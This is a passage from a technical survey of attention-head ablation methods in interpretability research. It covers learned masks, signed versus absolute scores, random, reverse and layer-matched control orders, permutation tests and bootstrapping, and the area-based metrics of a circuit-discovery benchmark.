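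Researchers can also learn the masks by letting every $\xi_i$ take values between 0 and 1, freezing the model's weights, and adjusting all the masks together by gradient descent. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The fitting takes minutes. They fitted the masks twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head that stays on despite the push towards 0 helps the task, and one that stays off despite the push towards 1 hurts it. A head that follows the push both times is irrelevant.

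Learned masks are unstable. Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting with ten random seeds. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads counted as helpful for a set of grammar tasks in at least one run, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. A single run may therefore pick out just one of several groups of heads that could do the task. Plotting a curve for each of several runs would be safer.

Learned scores can be much better than gradient scores when few heads remain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, compared the two kinds of score on BERT with frozen weights and equal compute. With 24 of the 144 heads left, accuracy on a three-way sentence classification task was above 70% with learned scores and below 50% with gradient scores.

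Many mask methods produce a single set of heads instead of an order. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) kept 34 of GPT-2's heads and reached 95.8% accuracy on the Mary task, which gives one point instead of a curve. The result is not directly comparable with removing heads alone, because the masks also removed half of the MLP blocks.

### Newer comparisons

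*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares many of these approaches on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. It ranks connections instead of heads, so the results are only a rough guide to head curves. The table gives the area under the faithfulness curve on the Mary task. Higher is better, and the area can exceed 1 because faithfulness can.

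| How connections were scored | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Learned masks | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Gradient scores combined with learned masks | 2.23 | 1.88 |
| Edin and colleagues' modified gradients | 2.24 | 2.02 |
| Activation patching, one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 |

The combined method comes from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025). No method is best in both GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5. Patching one connection at a time performs best in GPT-2 but is well behind in Qwen-2.5, where attribution patching does no better than random. A failed ablation curve based on one ranking score in one model is therefore weak evidence about that model.

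Edin and colleagues changed how gradients pass through the attention step, to estimate the effect of disturbing several things together. Zhang and Wang compared the same method's scores with the effect of patching one head alone, and found them less accurate than those from plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Wang tested only single-head effects. A removal curve depends on joint effects, so a score that does badly on Zhang and Wang's test could still produce a good curve.

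### Signed and absolute scores

Some heads make a model worse at a task, like the Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. A signed score puts such a head at the bottom of the ranking, while an absolute score can put it near the top. Suppose a model has a margin of 1.5 between "Mary" and "John", to which heads A, B, C and D contribute +2, +1, 0 and −1.5. If the contributions simply add up, the margin changes as follows:

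| Heads removed | Signed, highest first | Absolute, highest first | Signed, lowest first | Absolute, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the absolute score, the highest-first curve goes back up at the second removal, because that removes head D, which was lowering the margin. A reader could mistake this rise for noise or a bad ranking. With the signed score, the lowest-first curve rises above the intact model's margin before it falls.

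Held and Yang found a head in XLM-R that helped with Swahili but hurt with all 14 other languages they tested. Removing the heads with negative Shapley values raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 points across the 15 languages. When they instead chose the same number of heads by the gradient score, which ignores signs, accuracy mostly stayed about the same.

Signed scores suit a test of which heads the model needs to do the task well, while absolute scores suit an account of everything that affects its answer. Hanna and colleagues want the second, so they choose connections by absolute score. The choice of score can also change which method looks best. Edin and colleagues' method was clearly ahead of integrated gradients in the signed comparison, but the two methods were about level on the benchmark's other measure, for which Edin and colleagues ranked connections by absolute score.

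The gradient score drops the sign on each prompt before averaging, which can also make the ranking misleading. A head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the rest scores high, although removing it may leave the average margin unchanged.

### Fixed orders, recomputed orders and the best possible curve

The simplest procedure is to score the heads once and remove them in that order, as Pinier and colleagues did. The alternative is to rescore the remaining heads during removal. In their comparison, Li and colleagues recomputed the gradient scores after every few removals.

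Recomputing the scores after each removal can detect a backup head that starts to matter only after another head has gone. With one-at-a-time scores, this would take $144 + 143 + \dots + 1 = 10{,}440$ evaluations in GPT-2 small instead of 144. The two procedures also test slightly different claims, so a paper should specify whether it used a fixed order, which tests a ranking of heads in the intact model, or a recomputed order, which tests a step-by-step search.

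Neither is certain to find the best set of heads at each size. The best performance achievable after removing exactly $k$ heads is

$$F(k) = \max_{|S| = k} P(S),$$

and plotting $F(k)$ for every $k$ gives the Pareto frontier, on which no other choice of heads does better at the same size. For most-important-first removal, the equivalent takes the minimum instead of the maximum. Any removal order produces nested sets, since the first ten heads removed are still missing when the eleventh goes. The best sets need not be nested.

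Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C. A alone gives 60% of the behaviour, B and C together give 100%, and neither B nor C does anything without the other. The best pair to keep is B and C, but the best single head is A, so no removal order is best at both sizes. Removing A first leaves 100% of the behaviour with two heads and 0% with one, while keeping A until last leaves 60% at both points.

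A least-important-first curve gives a lower bound on how well the best sets of heads could do, and a most-important-first curve underestimates the damage that the worst sets could cause. Finding the best and worst sets would mean checking every subset. Li and colleagues came closer to the best sets by learning a separate set of heads for each size. The resulting curve doesn't test a single ranking, but it gives a better idea of how few heads could be enough.

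### Scoring on one set of prompts and testing on another

The curve should be drawn using different prompts from those used to score the heads. When there are many heads and the scores are noisy, some heads will rank high by chance. If 144 heads all had no effect and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would still be about 0.26 on average. Removing that head would lower performance on the prompts used to score it, but not on new prompts.

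Using the same prompts to rank the heads and to measure the ablation curves can open a gap between the ranked and random curves even if the ranking is worthless. The ranking can fit noise in those prompts, whereas random orders are chosen without looking at them. The risk is greater for recomputed orders and learned masks, which have more chances to fit the noise.

Held and Yang computed their Shapley values on 512 development examples and measured accuracy on separate test sets. When Michel and colleagues reduced each layer to its single best head, they likewise chose the head on one dataset and tested it on another. For tasks built from templates, like the Mary task, a random split may be too lenient, since the same names and templates appear on both sides. It is better to keep some of them out of the scoring set. Anyone who tries several scores and keeps the one with the steepest curve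 needs a third set of prompts for the final plot.

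## Random and reverse orders as controls

The random-order curve shows how much of the damage on a most-important-first curve comes from the number of heads removed rather than which heads they are. If removing the top 20 heads cuts the margin between "Mary" and "John" by 60%, and removing 20 random heads cuts it by 55% on average, the ranking explains very little of the damage.

Removing heads in reverse order tests whether the lowest-ranked heads are really unnecessary. Suppose a task needs three of a model's ten heads, A, B and C, and a faulty score ranks A first and C last. Removing the top-ranked head breaks the task, while removing a random head would break it only 30% of the time, so the ranking looks perfect when compared only with random order. The reverse order exposes the error, because removing C first also breaks the task.

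If the reversed curve stays above the random ones, the lower part of the ranking contains few heads that the task needs. The score may still have ordered those heads badly among themselves. If a model can spare the bottom 100 of its 144 heads, they could be in any order and the reversed curve would look much the same. Read together, the two curves have these likely explanations:

| Most important first | Least important first | Likely explanation |
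|---|---|---|
| Below random | Above random | The score is informative at both ends |
| Below random | Close to or below random | The top heads matter, but so do some at the bottom |
| Close to random | Above random | The score picks out heads the model can spare but not those it most needs, or any removal does so much damage that no order can fall faster |
| Above random | Below random | The ranking is roughly backwards |

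### From deleting pixels to deleting heads

Both controls are older than the transformer. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used them to test heatmaps, which score each part of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's decision. They replaced 100 regions of 9 × 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, with random colours, most relevant first, and recorded how fast the classifier's score fell. They tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Their method extended an earlier test by Bach and colleagues, who flipped single pixels that could take only two values.

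On photographs like those in the classifier's training data, gradient-based heatmaps beat random order, at least at first. On another dataset, SUN397, the same kind of heatmap for the same classifier did worse than random. Without the random order for comparison, the falling curve might not have revealed this, since deleting enough of a photograph in any order will lower the classifier's score.

In an appendix, Samek and colleagues added the reverse order and measured the area between the two curves:

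$$\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}\right) \right\rangle.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, $L$ is the total number of deletions, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. They used this area to compare ways of deleting pixels. With the same heatmaps, blurring a region left so much information in place that even the most-relevant-first curve stayed fairly flat. When ablating heads, a small gap can likewise come from a weak ablation method or a poor ranking.

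Parnami, Singh and Joshi (2021) later used random orders as a baseline for head pruning in *Pruning Attention Heads of Transformer Models Using A* Search*. They counted how many heads could be removed within a fixed loss of accuracy, rather than measuring the loss after a fixed number of removals. They trained BERT, which has 144 heads, to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to 3 points from 92.46%. Their search repeatedly removed the head whose removal did the least damage, given those already removed, and it removed 96 heads within this limit. In 100 random trials, the most likely result was about 30 heads, and almost no trial got past 80. The search removed 60 heads before accuracy fell below 92.46%, so many heads were dispensable, but a random order soon removed one that wasn't.

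Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, compared five orders on one plot. They replaced each head's attention pattern in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with its average over many texts, so the head still moved information between positions but with weights that no longer depended on the input. They learned a score for how much each head relied on its normal pattern, then replaced the patterns starting from the lowest score, starting from the highest, at random, from the first layer to the last, and from the last layer to the first.

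The task was MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Starting from the lowest score preserved the most accuracy at every point, and starting from the highest preserved the least. The two layer orders served as controls for depth, and neither worked as well as the learned score. The differences were within a narrow range, though, because replacing all the patterns lowered accuracy only from 78% to 69%. Hassid and colleagues also trained a new classifier on top of the frozen model for each test, which may have made up for some of the damage.

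### Drawing the random curves

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Put all the heads in one list and shuffle it.
2. Remove heads in that order, measuring performance after the same numbers of removals as on the ranked curve, with the same prompts and ablation method.
3. Repeat with new shuffles.
4. At each number of removals, plot the average and a band that covers, for example, the middle 90% of the shuffles.

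With $M$ shuffles, the average after $k$ removals is

$$\hat{R}(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P\left(\{\pi_m(1), \dots, \pi_m(k)\}\right),$$

where $\pi_m(j)$ is the $j$-th head in shuffle $m$ and $P$ is performance after removing the set. The first $k$ heads of a shuffled list are a fair random sample of $k$ heads, so $\hat{R}(k)$ estimates the average over all sets of that size. A shuffle read backwards is also a fair shuffle. The same random curves can therefore serve as the control for both ranked directions, if they include the measurement points of both.

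The average can look very different from any single shuffle. In the earlier ten-head model that needs both A and B, the average falls smoothly, but each shuffle stays at 1 until A or B is removed and then drops to 0. After three removals the average is 0.47 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so a band of one standard deviation either side would run from about −0.03 to 0.97, even though every shuffle scores either 0 or 1. Percentiles, or a faint line for each shuffle, show the spread more accurately.

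The band also changes width along the curve. If the heads' effects simply added up, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the $N$ heads, the standard deviation across random sets of $k$ heads would be

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k(N-k)}{N-1}}.$$

For 144 heads, the spread across random orders is $\sigma$ after one removal, about $6\sigma$ after 72, and 0 after all 144. In a real model the band may narrow sooner, because performance can reach its floor in every shuffle. A few critical components can also make the band very wide. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six whole layers at random in each of five trials, and the results varied greatly because some draws included critical early layers.

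Instead of following each shuffle from start to finish, one can draw a fresh set of heads at every $k$, as *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* seems to do with its five random selections. Both designs give the same average in the long run and take the same number of evaluations. Errors persist with full shuffles, so if two of five happen to remove a vital head early, the average is too low from there on. Fresh samples make the errors at different points independent, so the average is more jagged but doesn't drift. Full shuffles are usually the better choice because the ranked curve also removes heads cumulatively, and because each shuffle gives a complete curve whose area and point of collapse can be compared with those of the ranked curve.

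*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* describes its random heads as selected "with replacement". This is harmless if it means that the same head can appear in more than one of the five selections. Replacement within a single selection would be a mistake, because some heads would be picked more than once. Picking 72 times from 144 heads with replacement gives only about 57 different heads on average, which would make random removal look less damaging than it is.

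### Which heads to draw from

The random heads can come from the whole model or only from the heads outside the ranked set. Shi and colleagues describe drawing only from outside the circuit as an easier version of their knockout test. In the ten-head model, removing A and B takes performance to 0. Removing two random heads from all ten leaves it at 0.62 on average, while removing two from the other eight leaves it at 1. Excluding the selected heads therefore widens the gap between ranked and random removal from 0.62 to 1, even though the ranking is the same.

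Excluding the selected heads from the random control stops working halfway along a curve. Once the ranked order has removed 72 of 144 heads, only 72 others exist, so the "random" set has to be the bottom half of the ranking, which is also what the reverse order removes. Beyond that point, there are too few heads left to draw. For a whole curve, it makes sense to draw from all the heads. Excluding the selected ones is more useful for a test at one small size, where it ensures that the control contains none of the heads under test.

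*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) shows how much the pool from which random heads are drawn can matter, although its experiment steered heads instead of removing them. Audio language models were given audio of six people speaking in turn and had to describe what one of them talked about. Das found 100 heads in each model that could redirect the description to any chosen speaker when forced to attend to that person's speech. In Qwen2-Audio, 66 of the 100 were also top-ranked in a related text-only model. Those 66 alone redirected the description 97.5% of the time, more than any of five random sets from outside the hundred. Random sets of 66 from within the hundred did so 93.6% of the time, so most of the effect came from belonging to the hundred rather than from being shared with the text model.

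### Matching the layers

Highly ranked heads often cluster in a few layers, and removing heads from some layers does more damage than removing them from others. A score that favoured the layers where removal does more damage would beat a random order, even if it could not distinguish between heads in the same layer. A layer-matched control accounts for this by removing randomly chosen heads from each layer, in the same numbers as the ranked set.

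Huang used both kinds of control on GPT-2 small's word-copying task. Of the top five heads, three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. Removing a random head from the whole model lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.029 on average, and removing a layer-matched one lowered it by 0.051, even though the layer-matched sets excluded the top five. Heads in those layers seem to matter more than average, but the layers explain only a small part of the 0.41 drop for the top five. Huang computed the controls by averaging the effects of removing heads one at a time, which took no extra runs of the model. The controls therefore don't measure the effect of removing five heads together.

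Layer matching leaves far fewer sets to choose from. GPT-2 small has about 481 million sets of five heads, but only 10,164 match the layers of Huang's top five without including any of those heads. Huang also made sure that the three replacements in the first layer were different heads, because replacing each head separately could have picked the same one twice.

For a whole curve, the simplest method is to keep the ranked order's sequence of layers and shuffle the heads within each layer. If the ranked order removes heads from layers 9, 10 and 9 in turn, the control removes randomly chosen heads from the same layers in the same sequence. At every step, both orders have removed the same number of heads from each layer. No layer runs out of heads early, because both orders eventually remove every head. The control will sometimes remove heads in the ranked set, as any draw from the whole model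 does.

A cruder method is to draw heads from anywhere in the range of layers that the ranked set covers, and it can give different results from layer matching. For Ultravox, another audio model, Das drew two sets this way, and both steered the model better than eight of ten layer-matched sets.

Layer-matched random orders test a narrower question, which is whether the score identifies the heads that matter within each layer. If a behaviour depends on most of the heads in layers 9 and 10, the ranked curve may fall well below the ordinary random curves but no further than the layer-matched ones. In that case the score has identified the right layers but not which heads in them matter. That is still a kind of localisation, and it would not be visible in a plot with only the layer-matched control, so showing both controls is useful.

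Researchers can also match heads on other properties. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They worried that any heads that attend to images a lot might look important, so one of their controls matched heads by layer and by how much they attended to images, using five bands. If a band in a layer ran out of heads, they used the nearest band in the same layer.

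They then blocked 100 selected heads from attending to the image. For the two strongest sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126 more than it did when the image was irrelevant to the question. Across 250 layer-matched sets, this difference averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Matching the sets on attention as well did not change the conclusion. Blocking 400 random heads had an effect of only 0.025, so the number of heads blocked does not by itself explain the result.

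When they steered the same model by forcing heads to attend to a chosen part of the image, the random sets were far less consistent, with scores from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the selected sets clearly beat its layer-matched controls. Das found a similarly wide spread in Ultravox, where five layer-matched sets of 29 heads had success rates from 0.8% to 65.0%. In Qwen2-Audio, five sets of 34 heads stayed between 13.3% and 15.8%. A single random set could have made the selected heads look better or worse than chance in Ultravox, but would have given a close enough estimate in Qwen2-Audio. Finding out which case applies requires several sets, and a claim of statistical significance requires more.

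### Receiver heads in a reasoning model

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used a layer-matched control on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 1,920-head model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They studied "receiver heads", which focus on a few sentences in the earlier reasoning. For each head, they measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then ranked the heads by the kurtosis of these values, a statistic that is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. This score describes only where heads attend, so the ablation separately tested whether they matter.

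They chose 32 maths problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time and ran the model 16 times on each, counting an answer as wrong if it was not finished within 16,384 tokens. Receiver heads are more common in this model's late layers. For every layer, the control therefore removed as many random non-receiver heads as the main test removed receiver heads. Accuracy was as follows:

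| Heads removed | Receiver heads | Layer-matched control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 128 (7%) | No significant change | No significant change |
| 256 (13%) | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 (27%) | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Only the last row shows a significant difference between the two groups ($p = 0.02$). The difference remained when Bogdan and colleagues left out the unfinished answers, with accuracies of 29% and 39%. But accuracy fell by 26.8 points in the control, about three-quarters of the 36.4 points lost with the receiver heads. Most of the damage therefore came from removing that many heads from those layers, whichever heads they were. The lack of any clear effect at 128 heads also counts against localisation. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives the model many chances to correct its errors, which could explain why they had to remove so many heads.

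When 512 heads were selected, they made up more than half of the heads in some late layers, leaving too few others to draw for the control. For those layers, Bogdan and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads instead. For example, if 24 of a layer's 40 heads (60%) are selected, the control must also remove 24, but only 16 are unselected. The other eight have to be the lowest-scoring selected heads, so 20% of the layer is in both groups.

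In those layers the control is no longer random, because it removes the least important heads first, as a reverse order does. If removing low-scoring heads does especially little damage, this widens the gap relative to a random control, while the overlap between the two groups narrows it. The net effect is unclear, and it affects the only size with a significant result. Shuffling all the heads within each layer would have kept the control random, though the two groups in such a layer would share about 14 of their 24 heads on average.

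The significance test also treats the 32 problems as the sample, so it measures whether the gap is consistent across problems, but not how much it would change with another random set of heads. Das gives no confidence intervals for comparisons with random sets because the choice of heads can matter more than the choice of test items.

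## Measuring the gap between curves

A plot can show that a ranked curve falls faster than the random ones, but judging how large the difference is and how easily chance could produce it requires numbers. These numbers are easiest to interpret in a simplified model where each head contributes a fixed share of the behaviour.

### When head effects add up

Suppose $N$ heads have effects $e_1, \dots, e_N$, none of them negative, that sum to 1. Removing a set of heads lowers performance by the sum of their effects. In a random order, each head has a chance of $k/N$ of being among the first $k$ to go, so the average loss after $k$ removals is $k/N$ times the total effect. The average random curve is therefore

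$$\mathbb{E}[R(k)] = 1 - \frac{k}{N}.$$

This is a straight line from 1 to 0, whether one head does all the work or all the heads share it equally.

The most-important-first curve depends on how unequal the effects are. If $e_{(1)}$ is the largest effect, $e_{(2)}$ the next largest and so on, the curve is

$$P(k) = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{(j)}.$$

In economics, a Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. After the top $k$ heads are removed, what remains is the share that belongs to the bottom $N-k$ heads, so the removal curve is a Lorenz curve read from right to left.

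Take ten heads with effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and seven more that share the last 0.1 equally:

| Heads removed | Most important first | Random order (average) | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
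| **Area under the curve** | **0.16** | **0.50** | **0.84** |

To get the areas, put the share of heads removed on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and join the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule):

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{P(0) + P(N)}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} P(k)\right).$$

For the ranked curve, the nine points between the ends sum to 1.1, so $A = (0.5 + 1.1)/10 = 0.16$.

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, is $G = 1 - 2A$, which is 0.68 here. It also equals the reversed area minus the ranked area, $0.84 - 0.16$. It is 0 when all the heads have equal effects and reaches its maximum, $1 - 1/N$, when one head accounts for the entire effect. With ten heads, the maximum is 0.9.

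If all ten heads have an effect of 0.1, every removal order gives the same straight line. All three areas are 0.50 and the Gini coefficient is 0. Even a perfectly accurate score cannot separate the curves, because all the heads matter equally.

A gap therefore requires unequal effects and a score that puts them in roughly the right order. In the first example, a score that swapped the heads with effects of 0.5 and 0.1 would give an area of 0.24, and $1 - 2A$ would be 0.52 instead of 0.68. No order has a smaller area than the correct one, so an imperfect ranking can only understate the inequality. Interpreting $1 - 2A$ as a Gini coefficient assumes that no head has a negative effect. In the earlier four-head example, where head D lowered the margin, $1 - 2A$ is 1.92 for the signed order, which is above the coefficient's maximum of 1.

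### When they don't add up

In real models the effects of removing heads are rarely additive, so the random curve can be far from straight. In two of the earlier ten-head models, the area under the average random curve is only 0.32 when the task needs both A and B, and 0.87 when any one of five heads can do the whole task.

A random-order curve below the straight line suggests the heads depend on one another, while a curve above it suggests they can substitute for one another. A metric such as accuracy can also bend the curve upwards.

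The area under a ranked curve therefore means little by itself. An area of 0.45 is the best possible for a most-important-first order in the model with five interchangeable heads, far below the random average of 0.87, but it would be worse than random in the model that needs both A and B. The result should be reported as the difference between the ranked area and the measured random average, alongside both areas.

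### Could chance have produced the gap?

If a score contained no information about the model, the ranked order would be just another shuffle, equally likely to come first, last or anywhere else among the random orders. That gives a simple test. Draw $B$ random orders and count the number $b$ whose area is at least as extreme as the ranked one (at least as small, for a most-important-first curve). Then

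$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}.$$

The added 1 counts the ranked order itself. Leaving it out is a common mistake, and Phipson and Smyth found it in many genetics papers (*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, 2010). With 20 shuffles, $b/B$ is 0.05 or less when $b$ is 0 or 1. A worthless ranking would meet this threshold in 2 cases out of 21, a false-positive rate of 9.5% instead of 5%. The mistake can also produce a $p$-value of exactly 0. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes, with 1,000 shuffles per gene, in which about 30 genes would get a $p$-value of 0 even if none of the genes had any effect.

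With $B$ random shuffles, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/(B+1)$. With five shuffles, a common number in head-ablation studies, $p$ cannot go below about 0.17, however steep the ranked curve is. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles, and with exactly 19 the ranked order has to beat all of them. With 99 shuffles, $p$ is still at most 0.05 if up to four match or beat the ranked order.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states that the formula is exact if each shuffle affects the test statistic differently from every other shuffle and from the original order. With 144 heads, two identical shuffles are very unlikely. Ties are more common in small models and in layer-matched controls with few heads to choose from, and they make the test slightly too conservative. In the ten-head example with unequal effects, the order of the seven weak heads makes no difference, so 1 random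 order in 720 ties with the perfect ranking, and $p$ would not fall below about 0.0014 even with unlimited shuffles. With ten equal heads, every order ties and $p$ is 1.

The test compares the ranked order with individual random orders, not with their average. A $t$-test that used the standard error of the random average would only test whether the ranked order differs from that average. In the unequal ten-head example, the areas of random orders have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.015. A useless ranking with an area of 0.45 would be more than three standard errors below the random average of 0.50, even though a large share of random orders do better. More shuffles reduce the standard error but not the spread among orders.

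### One test for the whole curve

The measurement grid suggested earlier for GPT-2 small has 13 points between its two ends. If researchers tested each point at the 5% level and the points were independent, a worthless ranking would have a 49% chance of looking significant at one or more of them. Neighbouring points on a curve are strongly correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%.

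It is better to choose one summary before looking at the curves, and test only that. The area works well for a gap that runs along most of the curve. The largest gap,

$$\max_k \left[\bar{R}(k) - P(k)\right],$$

where $\bar{R}(k)$ is the average curve, works better for a deep but narrow one. To keep the comparison fair, the average should include the ranked curve, and each shuffle needs its own largest gap, calculated in the same way. Random orders vary more at some sizes than at others, so dividing each gap by the standard deviation at that size stops the most variable sizes from dominating.

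A global envelope tests the whole curve and also shows where the gap is. It is a band around the random curves, wider than one that covers 95% of the values at each size separately. *GET* (2019), a package for the statistical language R, sets the band so that a curve produced by chance has a 5% probability of leaving it at one or more sizes. As *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) explains, a ranked curve that leaves the band anywhere is therefore significant at the 5% level.

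Statisticians first developed these envelopes for patterns of points on a map. The version in *Global envelope tests for spatial processes* (2013) uses the $j$-th lowest and $j$-th highest values at each position as the band's edges. It needs many more than 19 shuffles, because many of the curves tie for most extreme when there are only a few.

### Resampling the prompts

Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the gap would change with other prompts, which the rank test does not measure because it treats the prompts as fixed. They draw a new set of prompts from the test set, with replacement and of the same size, and recompute the ranked and random curves and the gap between them. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as an interval. If they have saved each order's score on each prompt, they do not need to run the model again.

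This procedure keeps the ranking fixed. A stricter version also resamples the prompts used for scoring and ranks the components again each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits made of connections, with 100 resampled datasets for each of three models and three tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one, and found an average of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would share 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

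One cause is that the effect of a connection varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often close to half its average. For the gradient-based estimate from attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

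A ranking can be unstable without affecting the removal curve much, for example when only components of almost equal importance swap places, so it is worth bootstrapping the gap as well as the list of heads. Resampling can also improve the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that resampled its training prompts and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. Combined with two other changes to how the team selected connections, this produced circuits that behaved very much like the full model on several tasks.

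Prompts built from the same template are not fully independent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates activate distinct circuits, so it searched for each template's circuit separately. In a removal experiment, drawing whole templates at random instead of single prompts would give a more realistic interval if there are enough templates. With only a few, plotting a separate curve for each makes more sense.

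### The benchmark's two areas

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues turns each faithfulness curve into two numbers. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's connections, and $f(C_k)$ its faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk.$$

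CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1 (0 is best). The benchmark estimates both by measuring circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections and joining the points with straight lines. Because $k$ is the share of connections kept, the curve is a least-important-first removal curve read from right to left.

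If faithfulness is 0.8 for half of the circuit sizes and 1.2 for the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as if every circuit matched the model exactly, while CMD is 0.2. If faithfulness never goes above 1, CMD equals $1 - \text{CPR}$ and gives no extra information.

If the effects of connections added up, random circuits would have a CPR of 0.50. Mueller and colleagues instead measured 0.25 to 0.32, averaged over three sets of random scores, with a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. The lower end of the CPR range may be largely due to the grid. If a random circuit with half of the connections recovers nothing, the straight line from there to the full model still adds a triangle of area $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25$. The true curve between those two sizes could be much lower or higher, so a random baseline has to use the same grid as the ranked curve.

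The horizontal axis also determines which circuit sizes affect CPR most. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10% of the connections, but together they cover only a tenth of the axis, so two methods that differ only in how well they find very small circuits will have almost the same CPR.

Both formulas also work for heads if $k$ is the share of heads kept, but the results are not comparable with the benchmark's. The benchmark counts a head as all of its outgoing connections, and in GPT-2 small a first-layer head has many more of these than a last-layer head. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the highest and lowest possible CPR scores for a real model are hard to predict, so CPR is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same model and task.

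### Where an area misleads

When two curves cross, gaps in opposite directions offset each other in the difference in area. If a ranked curve is 0.1 below the random average over the first half of the removals and 0.1 above it over the second half, the difference in area is 0, even though the curves are close only where they cross.

The GPT-2 study in which random pruning sometimes did better than ranked pruning at rates up to 12% is *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026). It removed the lowest-ranked heads in each layer and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a set of maths problems, the intact model's perplexity was 28.4. At a pruning rate of 20%, perplexity was 33.4 with the ranking and about 38.0 with random removal. A single area between the curves would combine this clear advantage with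 the unclear results at lower rates. Plotting the difference between the curves at each size, with a band, would show the two results separately.

The nominal rates also differ from the share of heads actually removed. The 5% setting removed one of the 12 heads in every layer, or 8.3% of the total. The 10% setting typically removed two per layer, or 16.7%. Plotting the curves against the number of heads removed would show more accurately where they cross.

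A common alternative to the area is the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. The two measures can disagree. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small further in two ways, once normally and once against small adversarial changes to its inputs, which produced a "robust" model. Both models still solved the Mary task more than 99% of the time. Elimadi then ranked their 32,491 connections and measured circuits of increasing size:

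| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Connections needed for 70% faithfulness | 512 | 1,000 |
| For 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| For 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| For 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Area, logarithmic axis (maximum about 10.4) | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Area, ordinary axis (maximum about 1) | 0.94 | 0.96 |

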